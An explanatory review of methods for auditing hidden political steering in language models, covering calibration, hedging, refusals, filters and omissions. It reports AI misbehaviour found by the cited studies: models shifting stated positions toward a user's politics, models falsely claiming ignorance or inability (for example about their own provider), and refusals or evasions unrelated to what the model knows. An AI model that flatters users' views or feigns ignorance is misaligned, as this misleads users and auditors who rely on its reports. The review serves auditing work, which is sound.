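Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the wording of those steps often understates the models' internal confidence. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored how decisive the wording was, from 0 to 1, and compared the scores with internal measures of confidence. They also compared two chat models with versions given further training on reasoning examples. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness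 of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46 with this training, while one internal measure rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The larger reasoning model QwQ-32B averaged 0.63 for decisiveness and between 0.69 and 0.81 on three internal measures. DeepSeek-R1-8B was an exception, since its decisiveness (0.72) roughly matched its internal confidence (0.68 to 0.77).

A model that understates its internal confidence can still be overconfident. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, QwQ's wording scored 0.55 for confidence, but only 11% of its answers were right. By one internal measure, the understatement was 0.13 on olympiad mathematics and 0.28 on Humanity's Last Exam, and an auditor would be wrong to treat that difference as a sign of steering. The choice of internal measure also matters. The rank correlation between wording and internal confidence was 0.63 with a measure based on token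 probabilities, but 0.10 with one based on repeated sampling.

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into a chat model, can improve or worsen calibration depending on which confidence signal is measured. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base and chat versions, on multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities and of agreement between repeated answers, but improved the calibration of stated percentages and hedges. Percentages were still the worst-calibrated signal overall.

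Terranova and colleagues asked models the same 1,000 questions in seven languages, using professional translations and questions that required no local knowledge. The models were better calibrated in English than in any other language except French, where the difference was not significant. They were also more accurate in English, but adjusting for accuracy did not remove the effect of language.

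### Why errors cluster by topic

These general errors can look like a policy on one topic because topics differ in how well the training data cover them, how disputed they are, and how people ask about them.

A model that always states high confidence is more overconfident about rare facts, because it gets them wrong more often. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in every answer, and is right on 85% of questions about a large country's parliament but only 55% of questions about a small country's. It is overconfident by 10 points on the large country and 40 points on the small one, even though nobody has steered what it says about the small country.

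Disputed topics contain more questions with several plausible answers. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) show how much this can affect calibration. They used a separate predictor, already corrected topic by topic, to estimate how likely each answer from Qwen3-8B was to be right. For computer-security answers with an estimate of 70 to 80%, the predictor seemed well calibrated, with a mean confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model's reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 90.6% when it had not, although mean confidence was about 76% in both groups.

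The errors cancelled out because answers with several candidates made up about 39% of the total. If they had made up 80%, accuracy would have been 0.8 × 50.0 + 0.2 × 90.6 ≈ 58%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy would have been about 18 points. Questions about a territorial dispute could easily have that mix, while control questions about rivers and capitals would not.

The answer key is less reliable on disputed topics too. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) checked every answer that had been automatically marked wrong on 100 trivia questions. They corrected several marks and dropped a question about the origin of French fries because the answer is disputed. This raised DeepSeek Flash's accuracy from 86% to 91% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 88% to 92%, which removed 4 or 5 points of apparent overconfidence.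 Answer keys for contested history probably contain even more errors than these trivia keys.

The format of the answer can change accuracy, confidence or both. When Cacioli replaced percentages with ten verbal labels, the accuracy of five models fell from 59–76% to 0.2–4.2%, apparently because the prompt disrupted their answering. According to *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the order of the answer options in a popular test of truthfulness inflates the scores of models that favour certain positions. Timing can also affect calibration. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence was generally a little better calibrated when stated after answering than before, with the largest improvement in mathematics.

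Refusals can hide a gap between confidence and accuracy. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, which has an expected gap of zero. If a model refuses 40% of the questions on a topic and is 30 points overconfident on the rest, its measured gap is only 18 points. Most refusals in their test came from questions about words in books, and most of those were due to copyright. An auditor could mistake such a pattern for a rule about the books' subject.

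Translation adds another source of error. If an auditor asks about one country's politics in its own language and about the control countries in English, the comparison partly reflects the difference in language. Hedges are especially hard to compare across languages. Terranova and colleagues had native speakers judge how much confidence various phrases conveyed. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher ratings to phrases meant to express low certainty, while Japanese speakers gave lower ratings to phrases meant to express high certainty. An audit in several languages therefore needs control questions in each of them.

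### Which signals are steady enough?

No signal is reliable for every model. The table shows how well three signals separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC. The Gemma figures come from *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026). A dash means the study gives no comparable figure.

| Models | Stated percentage | Token probabilities | Agreement of samples |
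|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (Cacioli) | 0.55 | 0.70 | – |
| Four models answering without step-by-step reasoning (Kumaran) | 0.51–0.68 | 0.62–0.80 | – |
| DeepSeek Flash (Meyer and colleagues) | 0.96 | – | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Meyer and colleagues) | 0.94 | – | 0.79 |

The studies used different questions, so the figures are comparable only within a row. Cacioli also gives 0.999 for ten samples from Gemma, but that figure is based on how many of the ten were correct, which requires the answer key. Agreement alone would do worse, because a model can repeat the same mistake. In the test by Meyer and colleagues, all three extra samples repeated the original error in four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Sonnet's eight. Stated confidence did better than agreement in these two models, but the advantage is uncertain with so few mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement did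 better in small models.

A confidence signal that separates right from wrong answers well can still be sensitive to the wording of the question. When Meyer and colleagues reworded questions about the same answers without changing their meaning, confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average, and it crossed an 80% threshold for 4 to 9% of the answers. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), larger models' confidence changed less under such rewording.

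Large models' stated confidence is probably steady enough to use in an audit if the auditor asks for it separately after the answer, fixes the wording in advance and checks that the numbers vary. Percentages from small models are usually not worth collecting. Token probabilities are a good second signal for multiple-choice questions, where Terranova and colleagues found them the best-calibrated signal. They did worse than hedges on free-text answers, and they capture only part of a reasoning model's uncertainty. Repeated sampling is useful when the auditor can get only text.

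### How much a gap counts for

A finding is evidence of steering to the extent that it is more common in steered models than in unsteered ones. Suppose 80% of steered models and 50% of unsteered ones have an overall gap of 20 points or more. Finding such a gap multiplies the odds of steering by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. An auditor who initially thought steering 5% likely should now think it about 8% likely.

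Now suppose the gap appears on only one topic and is absent from controls matched for rarity, number of plausible answers, format and language. If this pattern occurs with 40% of steered topics and 4% of unsteered ones, finding it multiplies the odds of steering by 10 and raises the probability from 5% to about 34%. This is much stronger evidence, but steering is still less likely than not. Poorly matched controls might raise the false-alarm rate from 4% to 20%, which would reduce the factor from 10 to 2.

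These percentages are invented because no published study appears to have measured calibration on topics that a developer, deployer or state had verifiably steered. The nearest work is an audit task from Madras and colleagues, in which an AI auditor searches for disputed subjects, such as whether seed oils cause inflammation, that a model discusses without any hedging. The task's baseline, that a well-calibrated model leaves out hedges at most 33% of the time, is an assumption. The task also checks only the model's wording, not its accuracy.

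Researchers could obtain the missing rates with an open model. They would choose ten of twenty matched topics at random, add a hidden instruction about each, and have auditors who didn't know which topics were chosen calculate the gaps on all twenty. Repeating this with several models and kinds of instruction would show how often steering produces a gap confined to one topic, and how often such a gap appears without steering.

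## What do hedging patterns reveal?

Many political questions have no answer key, so an auditor can't calculate a confidence gap for them. But they can still check whether a model hedges more on one side of a dispute than the other. This check requires a reliable measure of hedging, but the two usual methods, word lists and model judges, both make errors that can look like steering.

### Counting hedges with word lists

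The easiest method is to count words from a list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a short list of hedges, such as "might", "perhaps" and "unclear", and another of boosters (words that strengthen a claim), such as "clearly" and "definitely". A match doesn't count if any of the three words before it is a negation, so "not clearly" isn't counted as a booster.

Word lists miss many hedges because people express doubt in so many ways. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) tested a list on text in which experts had marked the hedges. Of the list's matches, 89% were real hedges, but it found only 66% of the marked hedges. A longer list can still miss most phrases it wasn't written to catch. Kwon wrote a set of unusual phrases expressing doubt or hearsay, then added forty terms to catch them, which raised the share found from 25% to 92%. On a second set of similar phrases,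 the longer list found only 14%.

Word lists also misclassify words by ignoring context. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) examined interviews with the investor Ray Dalio and three other commentators. A word list flagged 547 of Dalio's sentences as highly certain, but a language model given the full sentences classified 40.8% of them as hedged or neutral. The list had scored "never absolutely totally confident" as certain because of "never" and "absolutely", and "a certain body" because of "certain".

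The errors also varied with the subject. By the word list, Dalio used more emphatic language in months when he talked more negatively (a correlation of 0.85), but by the model's classification the correlation was only 0.21 and not significant. The model's labels are also imperfect, but a second model gave similar results on samples. An auditor who relies on a word list could therefore find a difference between two topics that comes only from their usual vocabulary.

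It isn't clear which words count as hedges. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), three reviewers checked 536 terms from two earlier hedging lists. They judged 104 to be neutral and another 46, including "definitely", to express greater certainty.

Some hedges have little to do with the evidence. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) distinguishes wording that ties a claim to its evidence, such as "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", such as stock remarks about how complex an issue is. Performed hesitancy was about twice as common in 75 essays by language models as in essays by people. A model that hedges more than a newspaper does may just be writing the way language models usually do, so it is better compared with other models.

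### Using a model as the judge

A model judge reads the whole answer and can catch hedges that are not on any word list. On 200 sentences, Kwon found that a model detected 79% of the hedges and the word list detected 62%, with about the same rate of false matches. The model had to quote the words that expressed doubt, and Kwon's program discarded its answer if the quotation was not in the sentence. Auditors could easily copy this safeguard.

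For longer answers, the judge usually gives a score. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5. An answer scores 1 if it argues its case without caveats, 3 if it has several caveats but a clear position, and 5 if the caveats make the position hard to find. Counterarguments also count as hedging on this scale, though a word list would miss most of them.

Model judges also disagree with each other. Amayuelas and colleagues compared three on about 2,400 pairs of answers, and their hedging scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.73. One judge, Cohere's Command A, also rated its own answers as even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two judges did. Models can agree even less with people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human and model ratings of single answers correlated at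 0.14 for deference and up to 0.60 for guardedness, the measured trait closest to hedging. Averaging each model's scores over many answers improved the agreement considerably.

### The paired test

In a paired test, the auditor asks a model to argue for a position and then, in a separate conversation, to argue against it. The hedging gap for that topic is

hedging gap = hedging score (against) − hedging score (for)

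If the case for a higher minimum wage scores 2 for hedging and the case against it scores 4, the gap is +2. A model that hedges everything equally has a gap of zero, so its general caution cancels out. However, the test does not require the two cases to be equally strong, and an honest essay against a well-tested vaccine needs more caveats than one in favor of it.

Amayuelas and colleagues ran a large version of this test with 11 models from nine developers, 14 topics and 16 languages. The models wrote news articles, editorials and reports for and against each position, and Gemini 3 Flash scored about 12,300 pairs. On average, every model hedged more when writing against a position, and the mean gap was 0.43 points on the five-point scale. The gap was positive in every language, ranging from 0.18 to 0.71. It was about 1.6 times the average in English, so an English-only audit would have overstated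 the average gap.

The last column of the table subtracts the average gap of the other ten models from each model's own.

| Model | Hedging gap | Difference from the other ten |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B (Cohere) | 0.88 | +0.49 |
| Solar Pro 3 (Upstage) | 0.75 | +0.35 |
| Command A (Cohere) | 0.62 | +0.21 |
| Qwen Plus (Alibaba) | 0.60 | +0.18 |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0.38 | −0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.37 | −0.07 |
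| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | 0.36 | −0.08 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 0.29 | −0.16 |
| Mistral Small (Mistral) | 0.24 | −0.21 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 0.16 | −0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0.11 | −0.36 |

### When every provider shows the same asymmetry

The shared gap does not by itself show a political lean, because "for" in this test means support for whatever the prompt names, including democratic governance, migration flows, defense operations, medical services and school systems. Few people argue against medical services as such, and a sensible writer who had to do so would add caveats. The wording of the prompts may also have contributed, since the "for" prompts used words such as "promoting" and "advocating for", while some of the "against" prompts used "questioning" or "critical of", which invite a milder text.

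The gap appears in models from nine developers, so one company's secret policy can't explain it. The hedging scores are consistent with three other explanations. The models may have learned the gap from similar training text, or from human raters who prefer caveats on unpopular arguments. The developers may also have adopted similar safety rules, which would be deliberate steering by all of them.

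The differences between models are more useful for detecting one provider's policy. Both Cohere models are well above the average and both Mistral models are below it, which suggests that developers' training choices affect the size of the gap, although two pairs of models could match by chance. The two Chinese models, Qwen and Kimi, are on opposite sides of the average, so these results show no sign of a common national rule. Gemini's low figure needs some caution because Gemini was also the judge. Amayuelas and colleagues found that it did not favor its own answers, but they tested its even-handedness grades, not its hedging scores.

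### The same question about different groups

Auditors can also ask the same question and change only the group it names. Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026), in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, wrote 23 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as whether people from a certain country should have the right to own property. They asked seven models these questions about 205 national and stateless groups and collected 4,738 answers from each model. Because the declaration gives these rights to everyone, the researchers expected a plain yes for every group.

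An answer counted as hedged if it mentioned an opposing view, even briefly. It did not count if it raised the view only to refute it, or if it only described how well a country protects the right in practice. Two model judges both had to label an answer as hedged for it to count. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6% of the groups, and the other six models did so for 2.4% to 10.7%.

Hedging depended significantly on the group in four of the seven models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Javed and colleagues measured the size of the effect with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1. For a yes-or-no outcome such as this one,

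V = √(χ²/n)

where n is the number of answers and χ² (chi-square) measures how far the counts are from what one would expect if the group made no difference. V was 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.23 to 0.24 for the other three.

These effects are smaller than they look. With 205 groups, chance alone produces a χ² of about 204, which gives a V of √(204/4,738), or about 0.21. The three models without a significant result had values of 0.20 to 0.21, as expected from chance. After correcting for chance, V is about 0.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only about 0.1 for the other three models with significant results.

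The result for Claude Opus 4.1 may depend on a single answer. The model hedged for 3.9% of the groups, or about eight. If seven of them received one hedged answer and the eighth received two, χ² would be about 242, almost exactly the reported 240.8. But if nine hedged answers were scattered at random, two or more would fall on the same group about 16% of the time, so this pattern would not be significant. The usual χ² test is unreliable when the counts are this small. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result is much too strong to dismiss this way (p = 4 × 10⁻²¹).

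Even when a model's hedging really depends on the group, the cause may be its training data. None of the models hedged on slavery or torture, and they hedged most on the right to take part in elections, which governments and their opponents argue about in public. Adding "Given their history" to the questions made hedging depend on the group in all seven models. A model trained on many arguments about one group's rights may repeat them when asked about that group, without any instruction to do so.

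### When the answer depends on the user

A model may also change its answer depending on who seems to be asking. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In most of them, a simulated user revealed a randomly assigned political view through small talk, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two models judged whether the system took a position and scored any position from 0 to 10. A balanced overview that endorsed neither side counted as taking no position, so the results cover heavy hedging as well as refusal.

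GPT-5.5 took a position on abortion in 93% of its answers. On a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, its average was 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users, but in only 3% of its answers to everyone else. Gemma 4 never took a position. DeepSeek V4 Flash rarely did, but when it did, its average ranged from 0.1 to 8.2 depending on the user.

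Most systems were steadier on settled questions. On climate change, where a score of 10 represents the scientific consensus, four systems' average scores differed by less than 0.2 points between strong skeptics and users who firmly accepted the evidence. Grok 4.3 scored 9.6 when it had no information about the user but 6.8 with strong skeptics. Gemma's answers stayed near the consensus when they stated a position, but almost half of its answers to skeptics stated none.

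Much of this may be sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, which they learn partly because human raters prefer agreeable answers. All six systems followed the user's opinion on a harmless control question, whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda concludes that because the systems can adapt, their restraint on political topics is a choice. But the restraint need not come from a rule about abortion, since raters may reward agreement about pizza and penalize it about abortion. Timoneda also notes that the study identifies behaviour, not intent.

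An audit that gives the model no information about the user covers only one kind of conversation. Claude and DeepSeek never took a position on abortion when the user had revealed nothing, so such an audit would have missed how they treat conservatives. The auditor's wording can also reveal a political view. An auditor who suspects a cover-up may phrase the question in a way that changes the answer, and then mistake sycophancy for a content rule.

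Averaging over users can also hide changes. Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 have similar averages on abortion, 5.10 and 4.72, if answers without a position count as 5. But Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives when it took a position, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

A better audit assigns simulated users at random, runs the same paired questions for each kind of user, and reports the gaps separately. This requires many tests. Five kinds of user and twenty topics make 100, and the correction for multiple testing must account for all of them.

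### Declared neutrality policies

Some developers openly train their models to be balanced on politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company rewards in training. These include answering so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal" and discussing different perspectives on subjects such as abortion and gun control without taking sides. Anthropic also uses hidden instructions in its own app to encourage similar behaviour, but businesses that build on Claude can write their own instructions.

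Anthropic measures political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair take opposing political perspectives. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the model helps equally well with both, whether it acknowledges opposing views, and whether it refuses. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, compared with 66% and 31% for Llama 4. When GPT-5 was the grader, it gave the same even-handedness verdict as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs, although Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that the two graders weigh the instructions differently.

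In this test, caveats count as a sign of balance, but their overall rate can hide an asymmetry. If a model acknowledges opposing views in 46% of its answers, the rate could be the same for both sides, or 80% for one side and 12% for the other. A paired hedging gap would distinguish these two cases.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five wordings per topic that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. A model grader scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. It penalizes answers that dismiss the user's view, amplify the user's political slant, present political opinions as the model's own, cover only one of several legitimate viewpoints, or refuse without good reason. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models, and that strongly charged liberal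 questions biased answers more than strongly charged conservative ones did.

Both companies test their models by varying the slant of the prompt. Timoneda points out that they don't vary what the earlier conversation reveals about the user. A model can therefore do well on these tests and still treat users unequally, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did on abortion.

### Contested values and settled facts

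A model that follows such a policy will hedge heavily when someone asks whether abortion should be legal. The hedging is deliberate, so it is steering, but the developer has disclosed it. It therefore says very little about whether there is a hidden rule as well. If 90% of models with a hidden rule about abortion hedge on that question, and so do 85% of models without one, hedging multiplies the odds of a hidden rule by only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. (These percentages are invented.)

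Heavy hedging on a settled fact is better evidence of steering because the declared policies do not call for it. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to stay factually accurate on every topic. OpenAI penalizes one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. In Timoneda's study, all six systems scored at least 9.6 out of 10 on climate change and Nazism when they knew nothing about the user, so firm answers on settled questions seem normal. If 30% of models with a hidden rule hedge on a settled fact and 3% of other models do, hedging multiplies the odds that a model has a hidden rule by 10.

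The hedging may still have an innocent explanation. The model may have learned little about the fact, or it may be badly calibrated in general. Or a model trained to present both sides of the abortion debate may have started to hedge on well-established medical facts about abortion. But steering can also be disguised as neutrality, because someone must decide which questions a policy of balance treats as settled. A developer that wanted to protect a government could classify that government's responsibility for a massacre as a matter of opinion, and the model would then hedge about it.

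Auditors can test for spillover by choosing control facts that are as well established as the facts being tested and belong to equally heated disputes. Suppose a model hedges on 5% of settled facts about abortion, immigration and gun control, but on 45% of settled facts about one government's human-rights record. It states similar facts about other governments plainly, and peer models state all of these facts plainly. A general policy of balance would not explain this pattern, but thin or one-sided training data about that government could.

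## What do refusals and omissions reveal?

A refusal contains no claim that an auditor could check against the evidence, so it can't reveal a mismatch between confidence and evidence. But its form can show which part of the system produced it, which helps the auditor judge intent.

### Three kinds of refusal

Noels and colleagues sort refusals by how the system delivers them. The last column gives the usual assumption about where the rule sits.

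| Refusal | How an auditor recognizes it | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | The service returns an error and no answer | A filter outside the model |
| Fixed text | Clearly different questions get the same wording | A filter that substitutes a stock reply |
| Text written by the model | The wording varies | The model's training or hidden instructions |

An error may also mean that a server is overloaded. *ConsistencyAI* (2025), a test of factual consistency, sent 37,500 queries to a range of models. The researchers first blamed their own setup for the errors, so they sent the queries in careful batches and retried each failure up to five times. Ninety-five queries still failed. About 67 of them concerned the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and those errors came only from two models from the French company Mistral. Server overload wouldn't affect one topic more than others, so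 a filter is the more likely explanation. But the errors don't show whether the filter was meant to block politics, violence or hate speech.

Filters of this kind are common in ordinary safety work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, and in 2% of cases got an error showing that a safety filter had blocked the request. They sorted the other refusals by the reason given: no reason, lack of ability, the provider's policy, or ethical objections. Most models gave mainly ethical reasons. If a model normally explains what is wrong with a request but gives no reason when it declines questions about one government, an auditor should look further. However, the stated reason is not good evidence of the real one, because the model generates it like any other text.

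### Where five Chinese services block answers

Auditors can locate a filter much more precisely if they read the data that the service sends to their own browser. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues did this for five services in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026. They wrote 80 sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese information controls and asked each one in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They repeated the whole set five times in March 2025 and decrypted the traffic between browser and server.

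The services blocked at up to three stages: when the question arrived, around the web search, and while the answer was being sent.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once (of 240) | Most common stage | Share of the service's blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Answer | 79% |
| Kimi | 117 | Answer | 53% |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Answer | 62% |
| Qwen | 62 | Question | 74% |
| Doubao | 14 | Question | 89% |

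When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question on arrival, it did so in all five runs. They blocked answers much less consistently, and only about 8% of the affected questions had their answer blocked in every run. This makes sense because the question filter checks the same text each time, while the answer filter checks a newly written answer that may or may not contain a forbidden phrase.

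Blocked answers are unusually good evidence of deliberate steering. When asked who leads China, Qwen's model wrote that it was Xi Jinping and the server sent this to the browser, but the user saw only a content warning. Since the model had produced the answer, neither ignorance nor slanted training data can explain why it disappeared. Some services label the blocking, as DeepSeek's data did by giving "content_filter" as the reason for stopping, but others hide it. Doubao broke off its answers with an apology that looked like part of the reply, and Baidu-Chat sent the whole answer but displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two.

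Someone must have built these filters deliberately. The traffic doesn't show whether a particular block follows a government instruction or a company's own caution, and the services have changed since. Results in one language also may not hold in another. Qwen blocked two of three English questions about disputed sovereignty on arrival, but usually answered the same two when they were asked in Chinese.

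The study also shows that fixed text is poor evidence of a filter, since a model can evidently memorize a refusal. DeepSeek gave one refusal 36 times in exactly the same words, but the traffic contained no sign of a block, so the model itself had generated the text. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports the same opening words from an open model derived from DeepSeek's.

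Repeating the question is a better way to tell whether a filter or the model produced a refusal. When Ablove and colleagues repeated questions that had drawn refusals written by the model, it refused in only three of five runs on average, while the filters on incoming questions blocked the same ones every time. This test works only if the model's answers normally vary, since a model set to choose the likeliest word every time would also refuse consistently.

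### Pretended ignorance

A model may also falsely deny having knowledge or an ability. Lee (2025) describes a commercial example in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*. In one 86-turn conversation, a model readily analysed outside companies, but when the subject was its own provider, it said that the function was unavailable or that it would need internal documents. A single conversation is weak evidence, and Lee draws no conclusion about intent. Still, a company has an obvious interest in what its model says about it, so this is worth testing on a larger scale.

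The basic test is to ask for the missing fact in another context. For example, a model that won't discuss a finance minister may still name the minister as the signatory of a trade treaty. Sometimes repeating the question is enough. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that Chinese models that refuse, deflect or make false claims about censored topics sometimes answer correctly.

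A multiple-choice version is easier to run on many facts. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) used one to study models that give in when a user insists on a false claim. The researchers showed two models the true and the false statement outside the conversation, in random order, and asked which was true. Both models chose correctly more than 98% of the time, and more than 95% of the time on the claims from conversations where they had given in at once. With only two options, lucky guesses raise the score. A model that knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/2, so a score of 98% means it knows about 96%. Recognizing a true statement is also easier than recalling it, so an auditor should include some open-ended questions.

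Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, use a two-pass test. The model may decline questions in the first pass, and in the second the researchers repeat only those questions and instruct it to answer. In a hypothetical example, a model declines 50 of 200 questions on a control topic and 50 of 200 on a suspect topic. When it has to answer, it gets 10 of the declined control questions right and 40 of the declined suspect ones. The refusal rates are equal, but on the suspect topic the model mostly declined questions it could answer.

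Pan and colleagues summarize such results in a Refusal Index, the rank correlation between the chance that a model declines a question and the chance that it gets the question wrong. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to decline harder questions, and 0 means its refusals are unrelated to difficulty. Five open models averaged 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia, so even ordinary refusals are only loosely related to what a model doesn't know. The index changed little when prompts made the models more or less cautious, which makes it useful for comparing topics. An index near zero on one topic and near 0.5 on its controls would suggest that something other than difficulty decides what the model declines. However, Pan and colleagues tested general factual questions, so nobody knows how well the index detects a content rule.

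In these tests, a correct answer in the second context proves that the model has the fact, but a second refusal is inconclusive because the same rule may have applied again. A model may also withhold a fact for innocent reasons, such as training that discourages naming private individuals.

### Refusals about political figures

Noels and colleagues at Ghent University ran the largest comparison of refusals across countries, using 14 models from companies in the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel. The models include two versions of Google's Gemini, one with its optional safety filters off and the other with the default filters on. The researchers asked each model to describe 2,371 politicians, diplomats, activists, political scientists and military figures, and repeated the request in whichever of the six official United Nations languages it supported (Arabic, Chinese, English,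 French, Russian and Spanish).

This gave 156,486 answers. Another model compared each one with the person's Wikipedia page and marked it as a match, a mismatch or a refusal. About 3.3% (roughly 5,200) were refusals, and 8.8% described the wrong person or were otherwise unusable.

Models often refused most when asked about people from their developer's own country. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and had very high refusal rates in Russian. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when asked about Chinese figures than about others. Gemini, with its filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

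This pattern is hard to explain by ignorance. A Russian company's model was probably trained on more text about Russian politicians than about Bolivian ones, so if gaps in its knowledge caused the refusals, it should refuse less often about Russian politicians. But a company's worry about lawsuits or elections in its main market could produce the pattern as easily as a state order could. Most of the other models also showed no clear tendency to refuse about their own country, and some differences between languages have no obvious political explanation. Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese.

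The models also refused in different ways. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors. GigaChat, YandexGPT and, rarely, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan used fixed texts. All the models also wrote refusals in their own words, some of which had nothing to do with politics. For example, the marking model counted it as a refusal when Gemini, asked about Michael Collins, said the name could mean a well-known Irish revolutionary or a well-known American astronaut, and when Mistral, asked about a misspelled name, said its data ended in 2023. At a refusal rate of 3.3%, a modest number of such mistakes could affect the result for a single country, so an auditor should read a sample of the refusals.

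### Measuring what an answer leaves out

Counting refusals misses much of the content that models restrict. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics. Only 12 produced an error or an empty reply, but the researchers found substantial suppression within the answers. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, point out that recent models may recite an official narrative or change the subject without using phrases that a search for refusals would catch. They used a model to judge whole answers, counting such evasions as refusals. By this standard, a large Qwen model refused 92% of 340 sensitive prompts about China. This figure isn't comparable with ordinary refusal rates. The researchers also think it reasonable to refuse 30 to 40% of these prompts, since some incite insurrection.

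To identify an omission, an auditor needs a list of what the answer should have contained. Noels and colleagues build this list from the other models' answers. A separate model labels whether each description credits or accuses the person under three headings: international crimes such as genocide, human rights, and the UN's development goals. A point counts as expected if at least 80% of the models that gave a usable description mention it, and any model that leaves it out has made an omission. For 310 people born in developed countries outside the main blocs, at least one crime counted as expected, and GPT-4o left out at least one such crime for 9% of them.

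Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude tended to omit the most. Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but had high omission rates for them, so counting only refusals would have missed this. However, all three models also gave shorter answers than average, and shorter answers leave out more information whatever the subject.

The sample for China is also tiny. The models agreed on a crime for only 9 of 57 figures born there, so one person changes an omission rate by 11 percentage points.

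The 80% rule can miss omissions that several models share. With 14 usable descriptions, at least 12 models must mention a point, so the method cannot detect an omission shared by more than two models. The panel has three Chinese models. If all three omitted a crime that the other 11 mentioned, the share would be 11/14, or 79%, and the method would record no omission. Most of the panel is Western, so the method may also record an omission when other models reasonably differ on a point that Western models agree on, as Noels and colleagues acknowledge.

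The auditor could draw a better list from documents chosen in advance, such as court judgments and official inquiries, with an equal number of points for each country, and then ask for answers of a fixed length. If a model leaves out a finding, asking about it directly would help show whether the model lacks the information or omits it selectively.

### Searching for refused topics

All of these methods need someone to guess which topics a developer has restricted. Rager and colleagues automated the search. Their program starts the model's reply with words that introduce a list of forbidden topics and lets the model continue. It then repeats a cycle:

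1. It takes up to ten topics from the model's list and removes duplicates.
2. It has the model write six requests about each remaining topic and then sends it those requests.
3. It keeps the topic if the model refuses at least half the time, either to write the requests or to answer them.
4. It picks one of the topics found so far at random and asks for more in the same area.

The second step is essential because a model that continues a list may simply invent entries, or follow a hint in the opening words.

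The researchers first tried this on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose safety-training data are public. It was trained to refuse 36 kinds of request, from fraud to questions about its personal dreams. The search found 31 of the 36 within 1,000 prompts, according to the paper's summary, but the detailed results add up to 30, which matches the reported rate of 0.83. Asking the model what it refuses revealed 28 with fewer prompts.

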